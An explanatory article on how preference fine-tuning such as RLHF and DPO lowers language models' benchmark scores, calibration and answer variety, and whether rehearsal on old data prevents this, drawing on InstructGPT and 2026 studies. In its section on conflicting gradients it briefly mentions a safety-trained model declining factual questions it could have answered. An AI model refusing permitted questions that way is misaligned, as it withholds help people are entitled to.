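# What preference fine-tuning erodes in language models, and whether rehearsal preserves it

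## Preference fine-tuning, forgetting and rehearsal explained

Preference fine-tuning is a stage of training that pushes a large language model, already able to continue text, towards answers that people judge better than others. Much of a chat assistant's manner, such as its tone and the layout of its answers, comes from this stage. Researchers have reported that it also lowers scores on some older tasks and makes a model's confidence less reliable and its answers less varied. They disagree about how to interpret these losses and whether rehearsal (training on old material alongside the new, also known as replay) prevents them.

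### From text predictor to assistant

A language model begins with pretraining, in which developers run a neural network over an enormous body of text and adjust its parameters, or weights, so that it gives a higher probability to each next token (a word or piece of a word). The result, called the base model, can hold a great deal of knowledge and still be awkward to use. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) compares two models' responses to the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Both correctly named George W. Bush. Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta, then continued with the governor of Florida, an executive order on faith-based organisations and a description of the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a tuned model from the Allen Institute for AI, gave the dates of Bush's two terms and stopped.

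The next step is usually supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which uses the same training loss as pretraining but on example answers for the model to imitate. The preference stage comes after SFT, and its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used RLHF to build InstructGPT.

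RLHF starts from comparisons. People see a prompt $x$ with two answers and pick the better one, $y_w$, over the worse one, $y_l$. A second network, the reward model $r_\phi$, then learns to give each answer a number such that the difference between two numbers predicts the choice:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If one answer scores one point higher than the other, people should prefer it about 73% of the time, and if it scores two points higher, about 88%. Developers fit the reward model by minimising the average of $-\log \sigma(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l))$ over the comparisons they collected.

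The language model then trains to score well. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the standard objective as

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim \mathcal{D},\, y\sim \pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

where $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to answer $y$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, normally the SFT model from which training started. The first term is expected reward. The second is a penalty on KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another; in this case it is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the answers that the new model gives. An answer that has become ten times as likely as it used to be loses about $2.3\beta$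 of its reward. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the model near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it preserves some diversity where the model might otherwise collapse onto a single high-reward answer.

The penalty is weaker than a general guard against forgetting because it averages only over the prompts in $\mathcal{D}$. If that set contains no French, the formula doesn't measure drift in French, and any protection French gets is a by-product. The direction of the KL divergence also weakens the penalty. Suppose a model stops giving answers that together had half the probability, and scales up the rest in proportion. The penalty is $\beta \log 2$, or about $0.69\beta$, which a modest gain in reward can outweigh. If the two distributions were swapped inside the KL term, the penalty for the same change would be infinite.

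Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches for the same objective without a separate reward model. Since the objective has an optimum in closed form, Rafailov and colleagues could rewrite the reward in terms of the language model's own probabilities. Each answer gets an implicit reward, which grows as the answer becomes more likely than it was under the reference model:

$$s_\theta(x,y) = \beta\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,/\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

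The whole procedure then shrinks to one loss, averaged over $N$ preference pairs:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\sigma\Big(s_\theta\big(x_i,\,y_{w,i}\big) - s_\theta\big(x_i,\,y_{l,i}\big)\Big)$$

Each training step raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, and makes the largest changes for pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order. Because the loss depends only on the gap between the two answers, it can fall while both become less likely, provided the rejected one drops faster.

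Many recent models also go through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards a model when a program confirms that its answer is correct, as in mathematics or code. A comparison between a base model and a finished assistant therefore reflects the combined effect of several kinds of training, and a loss it reveals may not come from the preference stage.

### Why networks forget

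Catastrophic forgetting is a sharp loss of earlier learning when a network trains on new data. The term goes back to Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen, who trained a small network to add in 1989. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) recounts the experiment. The network first learned the 17 sums that involve a one, from 1+1 up to 9+1 and 1+9. It then trained on the 17 sums that involve a two. Within one to five passes over the new sums, accuracy on the old ones fell from 100% to 20%. After five more passes it was 1%, and by the fifteenth pass it was 0%. People who learn one list of word pairs and then a conflicting list also forget the first, but gradually.

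The cause is fairly simple. A network stores everything in one set of weights, and each training step moves those weights so as to lower the loss on current data: $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\nabla L_{\mathrm{new}}(\theta)$, with $\eta$ the learning rate. To a first approximation, the loss on the old task changes by

$$\Delta L_{\mathrm{old}} \approx -\eta\, \nabla L_{\mathrm{old}}(\theta)\cdot\nabla L_{\mathrm{new}}(\theta)$$

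Training on the new task helps the old one when the gradients for the two tasks point in broadly the same direction, and harms it when they conflict. The update has no term that measures this harm, so the old behaviour is preserved only if the two tasks happen to overlap enough.

Overlap can be considerable, though. French also describes 1993 work by Ken McRae and Phil Hetherington, who first trained networks on random samples from a highly structured domain and found that new learning then no longer caused catastrophic interference. A pretrained language model looks much more like those networks than like the 1989 network that learned to add, so the 1989 result is a reason to check language models for forgetting, but it doesn't reliably indicate how much they will forget.

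### The remedies

Rehearsal, the oldest remedy for forgetting, mixes some of the old items in with the new so that the gradient once again includes the old task. Because the old data may be gone, Anthony Robins proposed in 1995 feeding the trained network random inputs, recording its outputs, and rehearsing on those pairs. This is easier with language models because they already generate text. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, trained a tiny model in turn on addition, reversing digits, sorting digits and addition modulo 1000. With ordinary training, accuracy on the earlier tasks collapsed. When the researchers froze a copy of the model before each new task and mixed in examples sampled from it, the forgetting disappeared.

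Other remedies leave the data alone and constrain the model's outputs or its weights.

| Remedy | How it works | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Stored rehearsal | Mixes old training examples into the new training | The old data, or a close substitute |
| Self-generated rehearsal | Mixes in text that the earlier model produces | A frozen copy of the earlier model, and computing time for sampling |
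| KL divergence on old data | Penalises changes in next-token probabilities on old text | A frozen copy of the earlier model, plus old, substitute or self-generated text |
| Penalties on weight change | Charge a cost for moving weights, in some versions a higher one for weights that mattered most to old tasks | The earlier weights; the selective versions also need old data to estimate which weights matter |
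| Gradient projection | Removes from each update the part that would most disturb old outputs | Old data, or directions in weight space computed from it beforehand |
| Weight averaging | Takes a weighted mean of the parameters before and after tuning | Both sets of weights, and some test of old abilities to choose the mix |

Unlike the penalty in RLHF, which applies to new prompts, the KL divergence in the third row applies to old text. Marek and colleagues also use it in the opposite direction, so that it penalizes the model for dropping anything it used to produce.

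The method of rehearsal can determine whether it reduces forgetting or makes it worse. In their one experiment at the billion-parameter scale, Marek and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small tuned model, to write Verilog, a language for describing hardware. They did not have Meta's pretraining data, but when they prompted the model with only the marker that opens a text, it produced plausible web documents, including the title of a clinical trial, a retelling of Cinderella and the first lines of a Python script. A KL penalty on this text almost eliminated forgetting, and so did a KL penalty on another developer's pretraining data. Plain next-token training on the other developer's data caused more forgetting than no rehearsal, possibly because the model was also learning to imitate an unfamiliar collection of text. Marek and colleagues trained the model on code rather than preferences,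 and they measured forgetting as the drop in average accuracy on three science and general-knowledge benchmarks.

### Calibration and pass@k

Accuracy misses two of the losses that people attribute to preference fine-tuning. The first is a loss of calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. Confidence can be the probability that the model gives to its answer or a percentage that it states in words. The usual summary is expected calibration error (ECE). Sort $n$ answers into $M$ groups $B_1,\dots,B_M$ by confidence, and compute

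$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

where acc is the share of correct answers in a group and conf is its average confidence. If a model gives half of its answers with 90% confidence and gets 70% of those right, and gives the other half with 60% confidence and gets 60% right, its ECE is 0.10. A low ECE is no proof of useful confidence. A model that attaches 50% to everything and is right half the time scores a perfect zero.

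Loss of variety needs a measure based on repeated sampling. For problems with checkable answers, that measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. Researchers usually draw $n \geq k$ samples per problem, count the $c$ correct ones, and average over problems:

$$\mathrm{pass@}k = \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{problems}}\left[1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}\right]$$

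The fraction is the chance that $k$ answers picked at random from the $n$ are all wrong. On a test of two problems, one model might solve each problem half the time, while another always solves one and never the other. Both have a pass@1 of 50%, but at $k=10$ the first model reaches 99.9% and the second stays at 50%. A model's pass@1 can therefore improve even as it becomes unable to solve some problems.

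### What a falling score can mean

When a tuned model does worse than its base model at some task, the ability may have been erased, meaning that no prompt or internal measurement reveals it and the model relearns it no faster than a model that never had it. The ability may instead be hidden, meaning that ordinary prompts no longer bring it out but other prompts, internal measurements or brief retraining do. A third possibility is that the default answer has changed, so the model does something else when the prompt leaves the choice open, but a plain instruction brings the old behaviour back. The distinction between a hidden ability and a changed default is not sharp, since it depends on what counts as an ordinary prompt, but the practical difference is large because a user can undo a changed default by asking.

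Hermann Ebbinghaus used the relearning test on human memory in the nineteenth century, and French describes how later researchers applied it to networks that seemed to have forgotten everything. Many of those networks, though not all, recovered their old associations very quickly. Researchers who deliberately remove knowledge from models have since refined the test. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* describes retraining on paragraphs about the removed topic that leave out the answers to the test questions, so that a recovered answer must come from something already in the model. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) compares models treated with removal methods to models retrained without the removed material. After re-exposure to five examples, models treated with two of the methods regained high accuracy sooner than the retrained models did.

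 In *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026), recovery under this kind of retraining levelled off within two passes over the paragraphs.

Whether fine-tuning suppresses a skill or erases it can depend on how long the fine-tuning lasts. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment with a layered artificial grammar, in which fine-tuning suppressed some of the rules and the researchers then retrained the network on the original grammar from many different points during fine-tuning. Early on, the network relearned the upper-level rules much faster than a fresh network learned them. After longer fine-tuning that advantage was gone, which means that rules that had at first only been suppressed were now close to erased. A fresh network learned the simplest rules in very few steps, but the fine-tuned network took longer because it first had to undo the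 suppression. Slow relearning of an easy skill is therefore weak evidence that the skill was erased.

A score can even recover by itself. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, trained a model on two sets of invented biographies and then on new ones whose answers overlapped with only one of the sets. Recall of the other set collapsed, partly returned although those biographies never reappeared, and then slowly eroded. They argue that the new training first shifts all the old internal representations in a common direction, which makes the facts unreadable but leaves their arrangement intact. Changes specific to each fact build up later and do the lasting harm. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, had already named the recoverable kind "spurious forgetting". These experiments provide tests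 that could be applied to preference fine-tuning, but none of them used it, so they leave open what the tests would find.

A repair can also mask a loss, meaning that it restores a measured score while the loss persists in whatever nobody measures. A model drilled on multiple-choice science questions might regain its old accuracy and still explain science worse than before. The three benchmarks in the Verilog experiment would not have detected a loss of calibration or variety. Detecting masking requires testing something the repair did not target.

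Researchers have four main explanations for the declines seen after preference fine-tuning. One is that tuning overwrites abilities and rehearsal protects them. Another is that the abilities survive, but ordinary prompts no longer elicit them. A third is that the training objective rewards narrower answers, which would therefore appear even in a model that had forgotten nothing. The fourth is that well-run training causes little forgetting, and large declines mostly result from poor choices of data, learning rate or model size.

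## The view that tuning overwrites abilities and rehearsal protects them

On this view, a model that reads passages less well after preference fine-tuning has lost part of what it learned, because the new training changed weights that the skill depended on. The training loss didn't measure that skill, so the remedy is to add back something that does. The oldest evidence comes from InstructGPT, which OpenAI described in 2022, and most of the rest dates from 2026.

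### InstructGPT and the pretraining mix

Ouyang and colleagues started from GPT-3, a base model, in sizes of 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. After SFT, they ran RLHF with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, on about 31,000 prompts from OpenAI's customers. People much preferred the tuned models' answers to GPT-3's, but scores on several public benchmarks fell. These included SQuADv2 (questions about a passage, some of which the passage doesn't answer), DROP (questions that need counting or arithmetic over a passage), HellaSwag (picking the sensible continuation of a description) and translation from French.

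To undo the damage, they added a term to the RLHF objective:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[r_\phi(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{pretrain}}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(z)\big]$$

The reward $r_\phi$ and the KL penalty with weight $\beta$ apply to customer prompts as usual. The $\gamma$ term rewards the model for giving high probability to a text $z$ drawn from GPT-3's pretraining data, so ordinary pretraining continues alongside reinforcement learning. The method is plain PPO when $\gamma=0$. Ouyang and colleagues set $\gamma=27.8$ and call the result PPO-ptx, which they released as InstructGPT. They used eight pretraining examples for every answer the model produced during reinforcement learning, which doubled the training time.

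The scores for the largest models show how much the extra term recovered. "With examples" means the prompt included a few solved cases before the question.

| Benchmark | GPT-3 | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, with examples | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| SQuADv2, without | 64.3 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP, with examples | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| DROP, without | 27.5 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French to English, with examples | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
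| French to English, without | 38.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| HellaSwag, with examples | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| HellaSwag, without | 78.1 | 74.3 | 80.7 |

The HellaSwag score ended above GPT-3's. SQuADv2 recovered fully when the prompt contained examples, and translation regained roughly three quarters of what it had lost. DROP hardly recovered when the prompt had no examples. Reinforcement learning may have had little to do with that, since a model trained with SFT alone already scored only 15.8 on the same test, though the comparison is rough because PPO started from a slightly different model. If the loss came before PPO, the pretraining term had to repair it, which is harder than preventing it.

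Ouyang and colleagues also tried a simpler fix, strengthening the KL penalty that RLHF already has. On the 1.3-billion-parameter model, they raised $\beta$ as far as 2.0, a hundred times its usual value, but SQuADv2 and DROP scores never fully recovered and the reward fell sharply. It made little difference whether the penalty pulled the model towards its SFT starting point or towards the original GPT-3. On the same model, any $\gamma$ of 20 or more restored both scores with only a small loss of reward. This comparison is probably the paper's best evidence for the overwriting view. Even a very strong penalty applies only to customer prompts, whereas pretraining data contains many kinds of text. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that the pretraining distribution itself was critical.

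Adding the pretraining mix to protect abilities made no large difference to which answers raters preferred, although the larger PPO-ptx models did slightly worse than PPO on prompts written for the older GPT-3 models.

The mix also apparently reversed PPO's increase in certainty on Winogender, a test of gender bias, at least with a bare prompt. The test uses pairs of sentences that differ in a pronoun, such as a mechanic saying that "he" or "she" has completed a repair. Entropy is 1 bit if a model gives the two sentences equal probability, and 0 if it gives all the probability to one. With the bare prompt, GPT-3 averaged 0.735 bits, PPO 0.618 and PPO-ptx 0.737. When the prompt asked for respectful and unbiased language, PPO-ptx's entropy was still lower than GPT-3's, at 0.696 bits against 0.796.

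But rehearsal also preserves the faults of the old text. TruthfulQA is a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. The smallest GPT-3 gave true answers to 31.2% of them. PPO raised this to 54.6%, but PPO-ptx lowered it to 29.7%, slightly below GPT-3's score. Human raters also placed this one PPO-ptx model slightly below GPT-3. This is probably because web text repeats the misconceptions and the $\gamma$ term rewards the model for predicting web text. The largest model kept most of its gain (28.4% for GPT-3, 75.5% for PPO, 71.2% for PPO-ptx), so rehearsal doesn't always undo the improvement.

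Longer training and less pretraining data both weakened the protection. When Ouyang and colleagues doubled the length of the PPO-ptx run on the smallest model, its scores on SQuADv2 and DROP began above GPT-3's and ended slightly below. With four pretraining examples per answer instead of eight, the model's loss on pretraining text often rose throughout the run.

We can't tell from these scores whether the $\gamma$ term stopped tuning from overwriting the reading skill or preserved the model's tendency to continue documents in the format the benchmarks use.

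### Rehearsing on a model's own text

OpenAI had GPT-3's pretraining data to hand. Most people who tune a model today don't have its developer's data, and the modern version of the argument is that they don't need it. Marek and colleagues train on the new task and add a rehearsal loss with an adjustable weight. One option for that loss is plain next-token training on old text. Another is a KL divergence from a frozen copy of the old model, $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$:

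$$\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_{\mathrm{old}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta\big]=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\pi_{\mathrm{old}}}\big[\log\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(z)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\pi_{\mathrm{old}}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(z)\big]$$

The term with $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ inside the logarithm doesn't depend on the weights being trained, so it drops out of the gradient. This leaves only the next-token loss on text that the old model wrote. The two options therefore push the weights in the same direction, on average, when the text is self-generated.

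The two methods differ in noise. Suppose the old model gives one word a 70% probability and another 30%. Next-token training uses whichever word was sampled as the only right answer, so even an unchanged model gets updated, and these updates cancel only over many samples. The KL version compares the new model's probabilities with the 70/30 split itself, so an unchanged model gets no update. Marek and colleagues attribute the KL version's better results on self-generated text to this difference and to their small batches, which leave more of the noise in each step.

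Their experiment with four arithmetic tasks is the clearest demonstration that self-generated text can be enough to protect earlier abilities. It is also an easy case, because the model had only 2 million parameters, the problems used three-digit numbers, and the copies it sampled looked exactly like the original training problems. A network trained on only a few rigid formats can generate examples of everything it has learned, which would be hard for a model trained on the web.

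In a more realistic test, Marek and colleagues pretrained a model with 205 million parameters on 30 billion tokens of educational web text, then fine-tuned it on 10 million tokens of mathematical text. With ordinary fine-tuning, the model learned the mathematics well but got worse on the web text. The KL penalty led to the least forgetting, whether it used real pretraining data or the model's own samples, and next-token rehearsal did almost as well. They also tried LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. With LoRA, the model learned less and forgot more than with ordinary fine-tuning, although many people expect LoRA to cause little forgetting.

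A finished assistant adds a difficulty. Developers usually compute the SFT loss only on the assistant's answers, so the tuned model may never have learned to write the user's side of a conversation. It therefore needs prompts to generate text, and nobody has a representative list of prompts covering everything the model has learned. Giving Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct only the marker that opens a text avoids this problem, because the marker imitates the beginning of a pretraining document rather than a chat. This works so well that it counts somewhat against a strict overwriting view. Meta's tuning evidently changed what the model writes by default but left its ability to write web documents in place.

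Marek and colleagues then trained this model on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a hardware description language. The two rehearsal losses, the KL penalty and next-token training, are equivalent only if the old model wrote the text. This helps explain why another developer's data worked with the KL penalty but made forgetting worse with next-token training.

Rehearsal also made faster training possible. In smaller models, a low fine-tuning learning rate reduced forgetting, but below a certain point, halving the rate only doubled the steps needed for the same result. With old sequences mixed into each batch, training at a high learning rate reached the target quickly without the usual forgetting.

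### The capacity limit

Rehearsal cannot help if the model lacks the capacity to store both old and new knowledge. Marek and colleagues cite estimates that current language models store between 2 and 4 bits per parameter, so a model with 6 million parameters holds at most about 3 megabytes. They pretrained models of this size on English and Spanish text, then fine-tuned them on Spanish. With a KL penalty on its own text, a model pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter, which is near the amount that makes best use of a fixed computing budget, improved its Spanish with no loss of English. For a model pretrained on 17,000 tokens per parameter, every gain in Spanish came with some loss of English, and changing the strength of the penalty only changed how much English was lost for a given gain. When Marek and colleagues set a fixed target for Spanish, every model reached it under a weak penalty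 but with severe forgetting, and the small or heavily trained models never reached it under a strong one.

This matters in practice because developers now train small models for a very long time to make them cheap to run, sometimes on as many as 60,000 tokens per parameter. Among models that had reached the same pretraining loss, the larger ones forgot less, although rehearsal affected forgetting more than size did.

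The evidence for the limit comes from models with at most 46 million parameters, and Marek and colleagues inferred spare capacity from size and loss without measuring what the models had stored. There is also reason to doubt that capacity explains much of the damage from preference fine-tuning. Learning Spanish requires absorbing a lot of new information, whereas a label marking which of two answers is better carries at most one bit, so fifty thousand labels come to about 6 kilobytes. The answers contain more information, and the model may well absorb some of it too, but lack of room seems unlikely to be why an assistant with billions of parameters would lose several points on a mathematics benchmark after training on a dataset of this size.

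### Rehearsal can help the new task

Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, found that rehearsal improved performance on the new task when data for that task were scarce. People usually assume that rehearsal hurts the new task, because it uses training steps that could have been spent on new data. Kotha and Liang pretrained models of 150 million parameters on general web text, then fine-tuned them on 4 million tokens from a target domain. They varied how much web text they mixed into the second stage, held the total number of steps fixed, and measured loss on the target domain alone.

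Some replay was better than none in every domain. Without replay, the model would have needed 1.87 times as much target data to reach the same loss on Flan (a collection of instruction-following tasks), 1.49 times as much for mathematics and 1.09 times as much for code. The pretraining text contained very little code, and code also tolerated the least replay. In separate experiments with a single learning-rate schedule, the benefit disappeared once most of the target data had already appeared during pretraining.

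Kotha and Liang offer two possible reasons, neither of which involves retaining old skills. One is that the first few steps of fine-tuning are unstable, and old data slightly steadies them. The other is that a model trained repeatedly on a small dataset overfits to its quirks, which other text may dilute.

The effect was smaller but still present at a larger scale. When Kotha and Liang fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to navigate websites, its accuracy was 32.86% without replay, and replaying general instruction-following data improved this by up to 4.5%. They also trained the base model on 200 million tokens of Basque, which is rare on the web, and replaying English-heavy web text improved accuracy on a reasoning test by up to 2%. Both experiments used next-token training on substitute data, the combination that increased forgetting in the Verilog experiment. The results don't conflict,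 because Kotha and Liang tested the new task and Marek and colleagues tested the old ones, but a developer could easily see the gain on the new task and miss a loss on the old ones.

### From imitation to preferences

Almost all of this modern evidence comes from SFT or continued pretraining (further next-token training on new text). This includes the finding in *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026) that even a small share of old data eases forgetting. Developers already use rehearsal in this kind of training. *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes fine-tuning Nemotron 3 Super, an open model, on a mixture that included some of its original post-training data as well as answers and reasoning that the unmodified model had generated. Fewer studies have tested rehearsal during preference training. Lin and colleagues compared it with weight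 averaging in RLHF, and other researchers have rehearsed a model's own successful answers during reinforcement learning.

The results of the small experiments may not carry over to large models. *Thomson* (2026) reports that when large models were trained further, simple SFT rapidly degraded general ability, even with a broad mixture that included generic replay data, while DPO was much more robust. If this holds generally, rehearsal is less reliable than the small experiments suggest, and preference training causes less forgetting for it to prevent. However, two other studies from 2026 found substantial losses under DPO, and each proposes a cause.

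### Which preference pairs do the damage

Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, looked for the cause in the data. They ran DPO on HH-RLHF, a public collection of human comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness, and asked which pairs cost the model most. Their main suspect is the reference margin, the gap between how likely the starting model finds each answer per token:

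$$\Delta p_{\mathrm{ref}}=\frac{1}{|y_w|}\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)-\frac{1}{|y_l|}\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in an answer. If the margin is large and positive, the model already favours the better answer, and more training on that pair moves the weights while teaching it very little. If the margin is large and negative, training has to overturn a strong existing tendency, which takes a large change.

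Length is the other suspect. DPO adds up log-probabilities over whole answers. Kim and colleagues write $\bar r_w$ and $\bar r_l$ for the average change per token in the log-probability of the better and worse answer, and show that the gap that DPO tries to widen equals

$$\bar r\,\Delta\ell+(\bar r_w-\bar r_l)\,\bar\ell$$

where $\bar r$ is the mean of the two changes, $\Delta\ell$ is the difference in length and $\bar\ell$ is the average length. When one answer is much longer, the part with $\Delta\ell$ can dominate, and the model can widen the gap by shifting the probability of every token without learning what made the better answer better.

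To test this, they sorted the pairs into five equal groups by estimated risk and trained a separate copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each group. They tracked the average score on five benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, code and instruction following. The group with the smallest reference margins cost 0.08 points and the group with the largest cost 3.48, while the riskiest group also taught the model least about human preferences. Length differences showed a weaker and less regular trend, from 0.38 points to 2.19. A third measure, similarity in vocabulary between a pair and general training material, did not predict forgetting at all. Kim and colleagues had argued that shared vocabulary would lead to conflicting updates, so this part of their account of the mechanism looks doubtful. (Similar pairs did teach the model less about preferences, and they kept the measure for that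 reason.)

They then combined the three measures and kept the 5% of pairs with the lowest risk. The results below are for helpfulness on the same Llama model. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems, and IFEval tests whether a model obeys explicit instructions. Preference accuracy is the share of unseen pairs in which the model gives the better answer a higher probability.

| DPO training data | Average of five benchmarks | GSM8K | IFEval | Preference accuracy |
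|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 76.86 | 84.91 | 80.55 | 61.64 |
| All 43,835 pairs | 71.51 | 76.27 | 70.68 | 65.40 |
| Random 5% | 74.77 | 83.17 | 80.20 | 64.80 |
| Selected 5% | 76.00 | 85.60 | 78.48 | 66.25 |

The model lost 5.35 points when trained on the full dataset and 0.86 when trained on the selected pairs, which also gave a slightly better result on preferences. Training on a random 5% of the data reduced the drop to 2.09 points, so most of the improvement came from using less data. Because every run made three passes over its data, the small runs also took about a twentieth as many steps. Selection contributed the remaining 1.23 points. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an Alibaba model, all the drops were smaller, at 2.31 points with the full dataset and 0.38 with the selected pairs.

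These experiments support half of the view. In them, DPO lowered scores on skills that the preference data did not cover, and lowered them more when the preference pairs required larger or less useful changes. The experiments also show that a developer can avoid most of the loss without rehearsal.

### Conflicting gradients

The other account blames conflict between the gradients of old and new tasks. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, tried to remove the conflict directly. They take small samples of general data, compute the gradient of the loss on each, and turn these into perpendicular unit vectors $u_1,\dots,u_M$. Before each update they subtract from the safety gradient $g$ whatever lies along those vectors:

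$$\tilde g=g-\sum_{j=1}^{M}\langle g,u_j\rangle\,u_j$$

A small step along $-\tilde g$ leaves the loss on the general samples unchanged to a first approximation, and it lowers the safety loss faster than any other step with that property. This holds only for those samples and for small steps, so the method recomputes the vectors during training. The main version used two vectors, one from up to 200 examples of helpfulness data and one from up to 200 examples of truthfulness data.

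Sun and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests, using SFT and then DPO on 10,000 safety examples. They compared their method with a rehearsal baseline that mixed in 10,000 general assistant examples. SimpleQA has short factual questions that small models mostly get wrong, and MMLU is a broad multiple-choice knowledge test. A higher StrongReject score means safer responses to harmful requests.

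| Training | SimpleQA | IFEval | MMLU | StrongReject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 3.33 | 64.33 | 73.50 | 44.83 |
| SFT, then DPO | 0.53 | 51.94 | 72.14 | 95.53 |
| The same, with general data | 3.49 | 56.93 | 70.86 | 73.16 |
| The same, with gradient projection | 3.03 | 63.96 | 70.64 | 97.14 |

Projection restored nearly all of the loss on SimpleQA and IFEval without reducing safety on this measure, but MMLU fell further than under ordinary training. The protection seems fairly specific to the chosen directions. In a run with DPO alone, SimpleQA fell to 1.57. Protecting only the helpfulness direction brought it to 1.94, while protecting only the truthfulness direction brought it to 3.17. This selectivity is good evidence that conflicting gradients cause some of the loss, because merely slowing training probably wouldn't favour one skill over another.

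It is less clear how much of the loss they cause. Sun and colleagues say interference is one of several sources, which also include how refusals are calibrated and which data are chosen. For instance, a model that learned caution from safety training might decline factual questions it could have answered. Like Kim and colleagues, they infer forgetting from lower scores and did not retrain the damaged model to see how quickly the skill returned, so we can't tell from their results whether the ability was erased or hidden.

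The rehearsal baseline did protect abilities, but it considerably weakened the effect of safety training. The starkest case was DPO on Llama3.1-8B-Instruct. Training on safety data alone cut IFEval from 67.28 to 41.22 and raised StrongReject from 56.59 to 97.66. Mixing in general data brought IFEval back to 64.51, but StrongReject dropped to 57.28, almost its level before safety training. The proportions of the mixture may partly explain this. In the SFT version of the experiment, adding general data raised the total from about 4 million tokens to 25 million, so safety examples made up only about a sixth of the tokens.

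## The view that abilities survive but are no longer called up

A benchmark score depends on whether a model has a skill and also on whether the prompt makes the model use it. On this view, tuning mostly changes the response to the prompt and leaves the skill alone. A passage followed by a question could continue with a short answer, a long explanation or another question, and a language model spreads its probability over all of these. One can write this as

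$$\pi(y\mid x)=\sum_t p(t\mid x)\,p(y\mid x,t)$$

where $t$ runs over the tasks that prompt $x$ might call for, $p(t\mid x)$ is the weight on each task, and $p(y\mid x,t)$ is the chance of answer $y$ if the model carries out that task. Suppose a base model gets 80% of questions right when it responds to the prompt as a reading test and 10% right otherwise. If tuning cuts the weight on the reading test from 0.9 to 0.3, accuracy falls from 73% to 31%, even though the model reads as well as ever.

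The formula is an idealisation, since nobody has found a tidy list of tasks inside a network. But unlike the overwriting view, it predicts that anything that restores the old weights on tasks should restore the score quickly, without reteaching the skill.

### Early evidence

Suhas Kotha, Jacob Springer and Aditi Raghunathan proposed this idea in 2023, in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference*. They found that a different prompt could bring back abilities that fine-tuning had apparently removed, and they attributed the loss to a change in how a model infers the task.

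In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) examined what fine-tuning changes inside small networks. In one experiment, they pretrained a network mainly to count how often the letter "a" occurs in a string, then fine-tuned it to count "b". In some versions, "b" always occurred exactly once more than "a" in the fine-tuning strings, so the network could succeed by counting "a" and adding one. After fine-tuning at a low learning rate, it no longer reported the count of "a", but removing between 5 and 15 neurons brought that count back and made the network worse at the new task. The researchers call a small addition of this kind to an existing skill a wrapper. Higher learning rates did more damage to the original skill.

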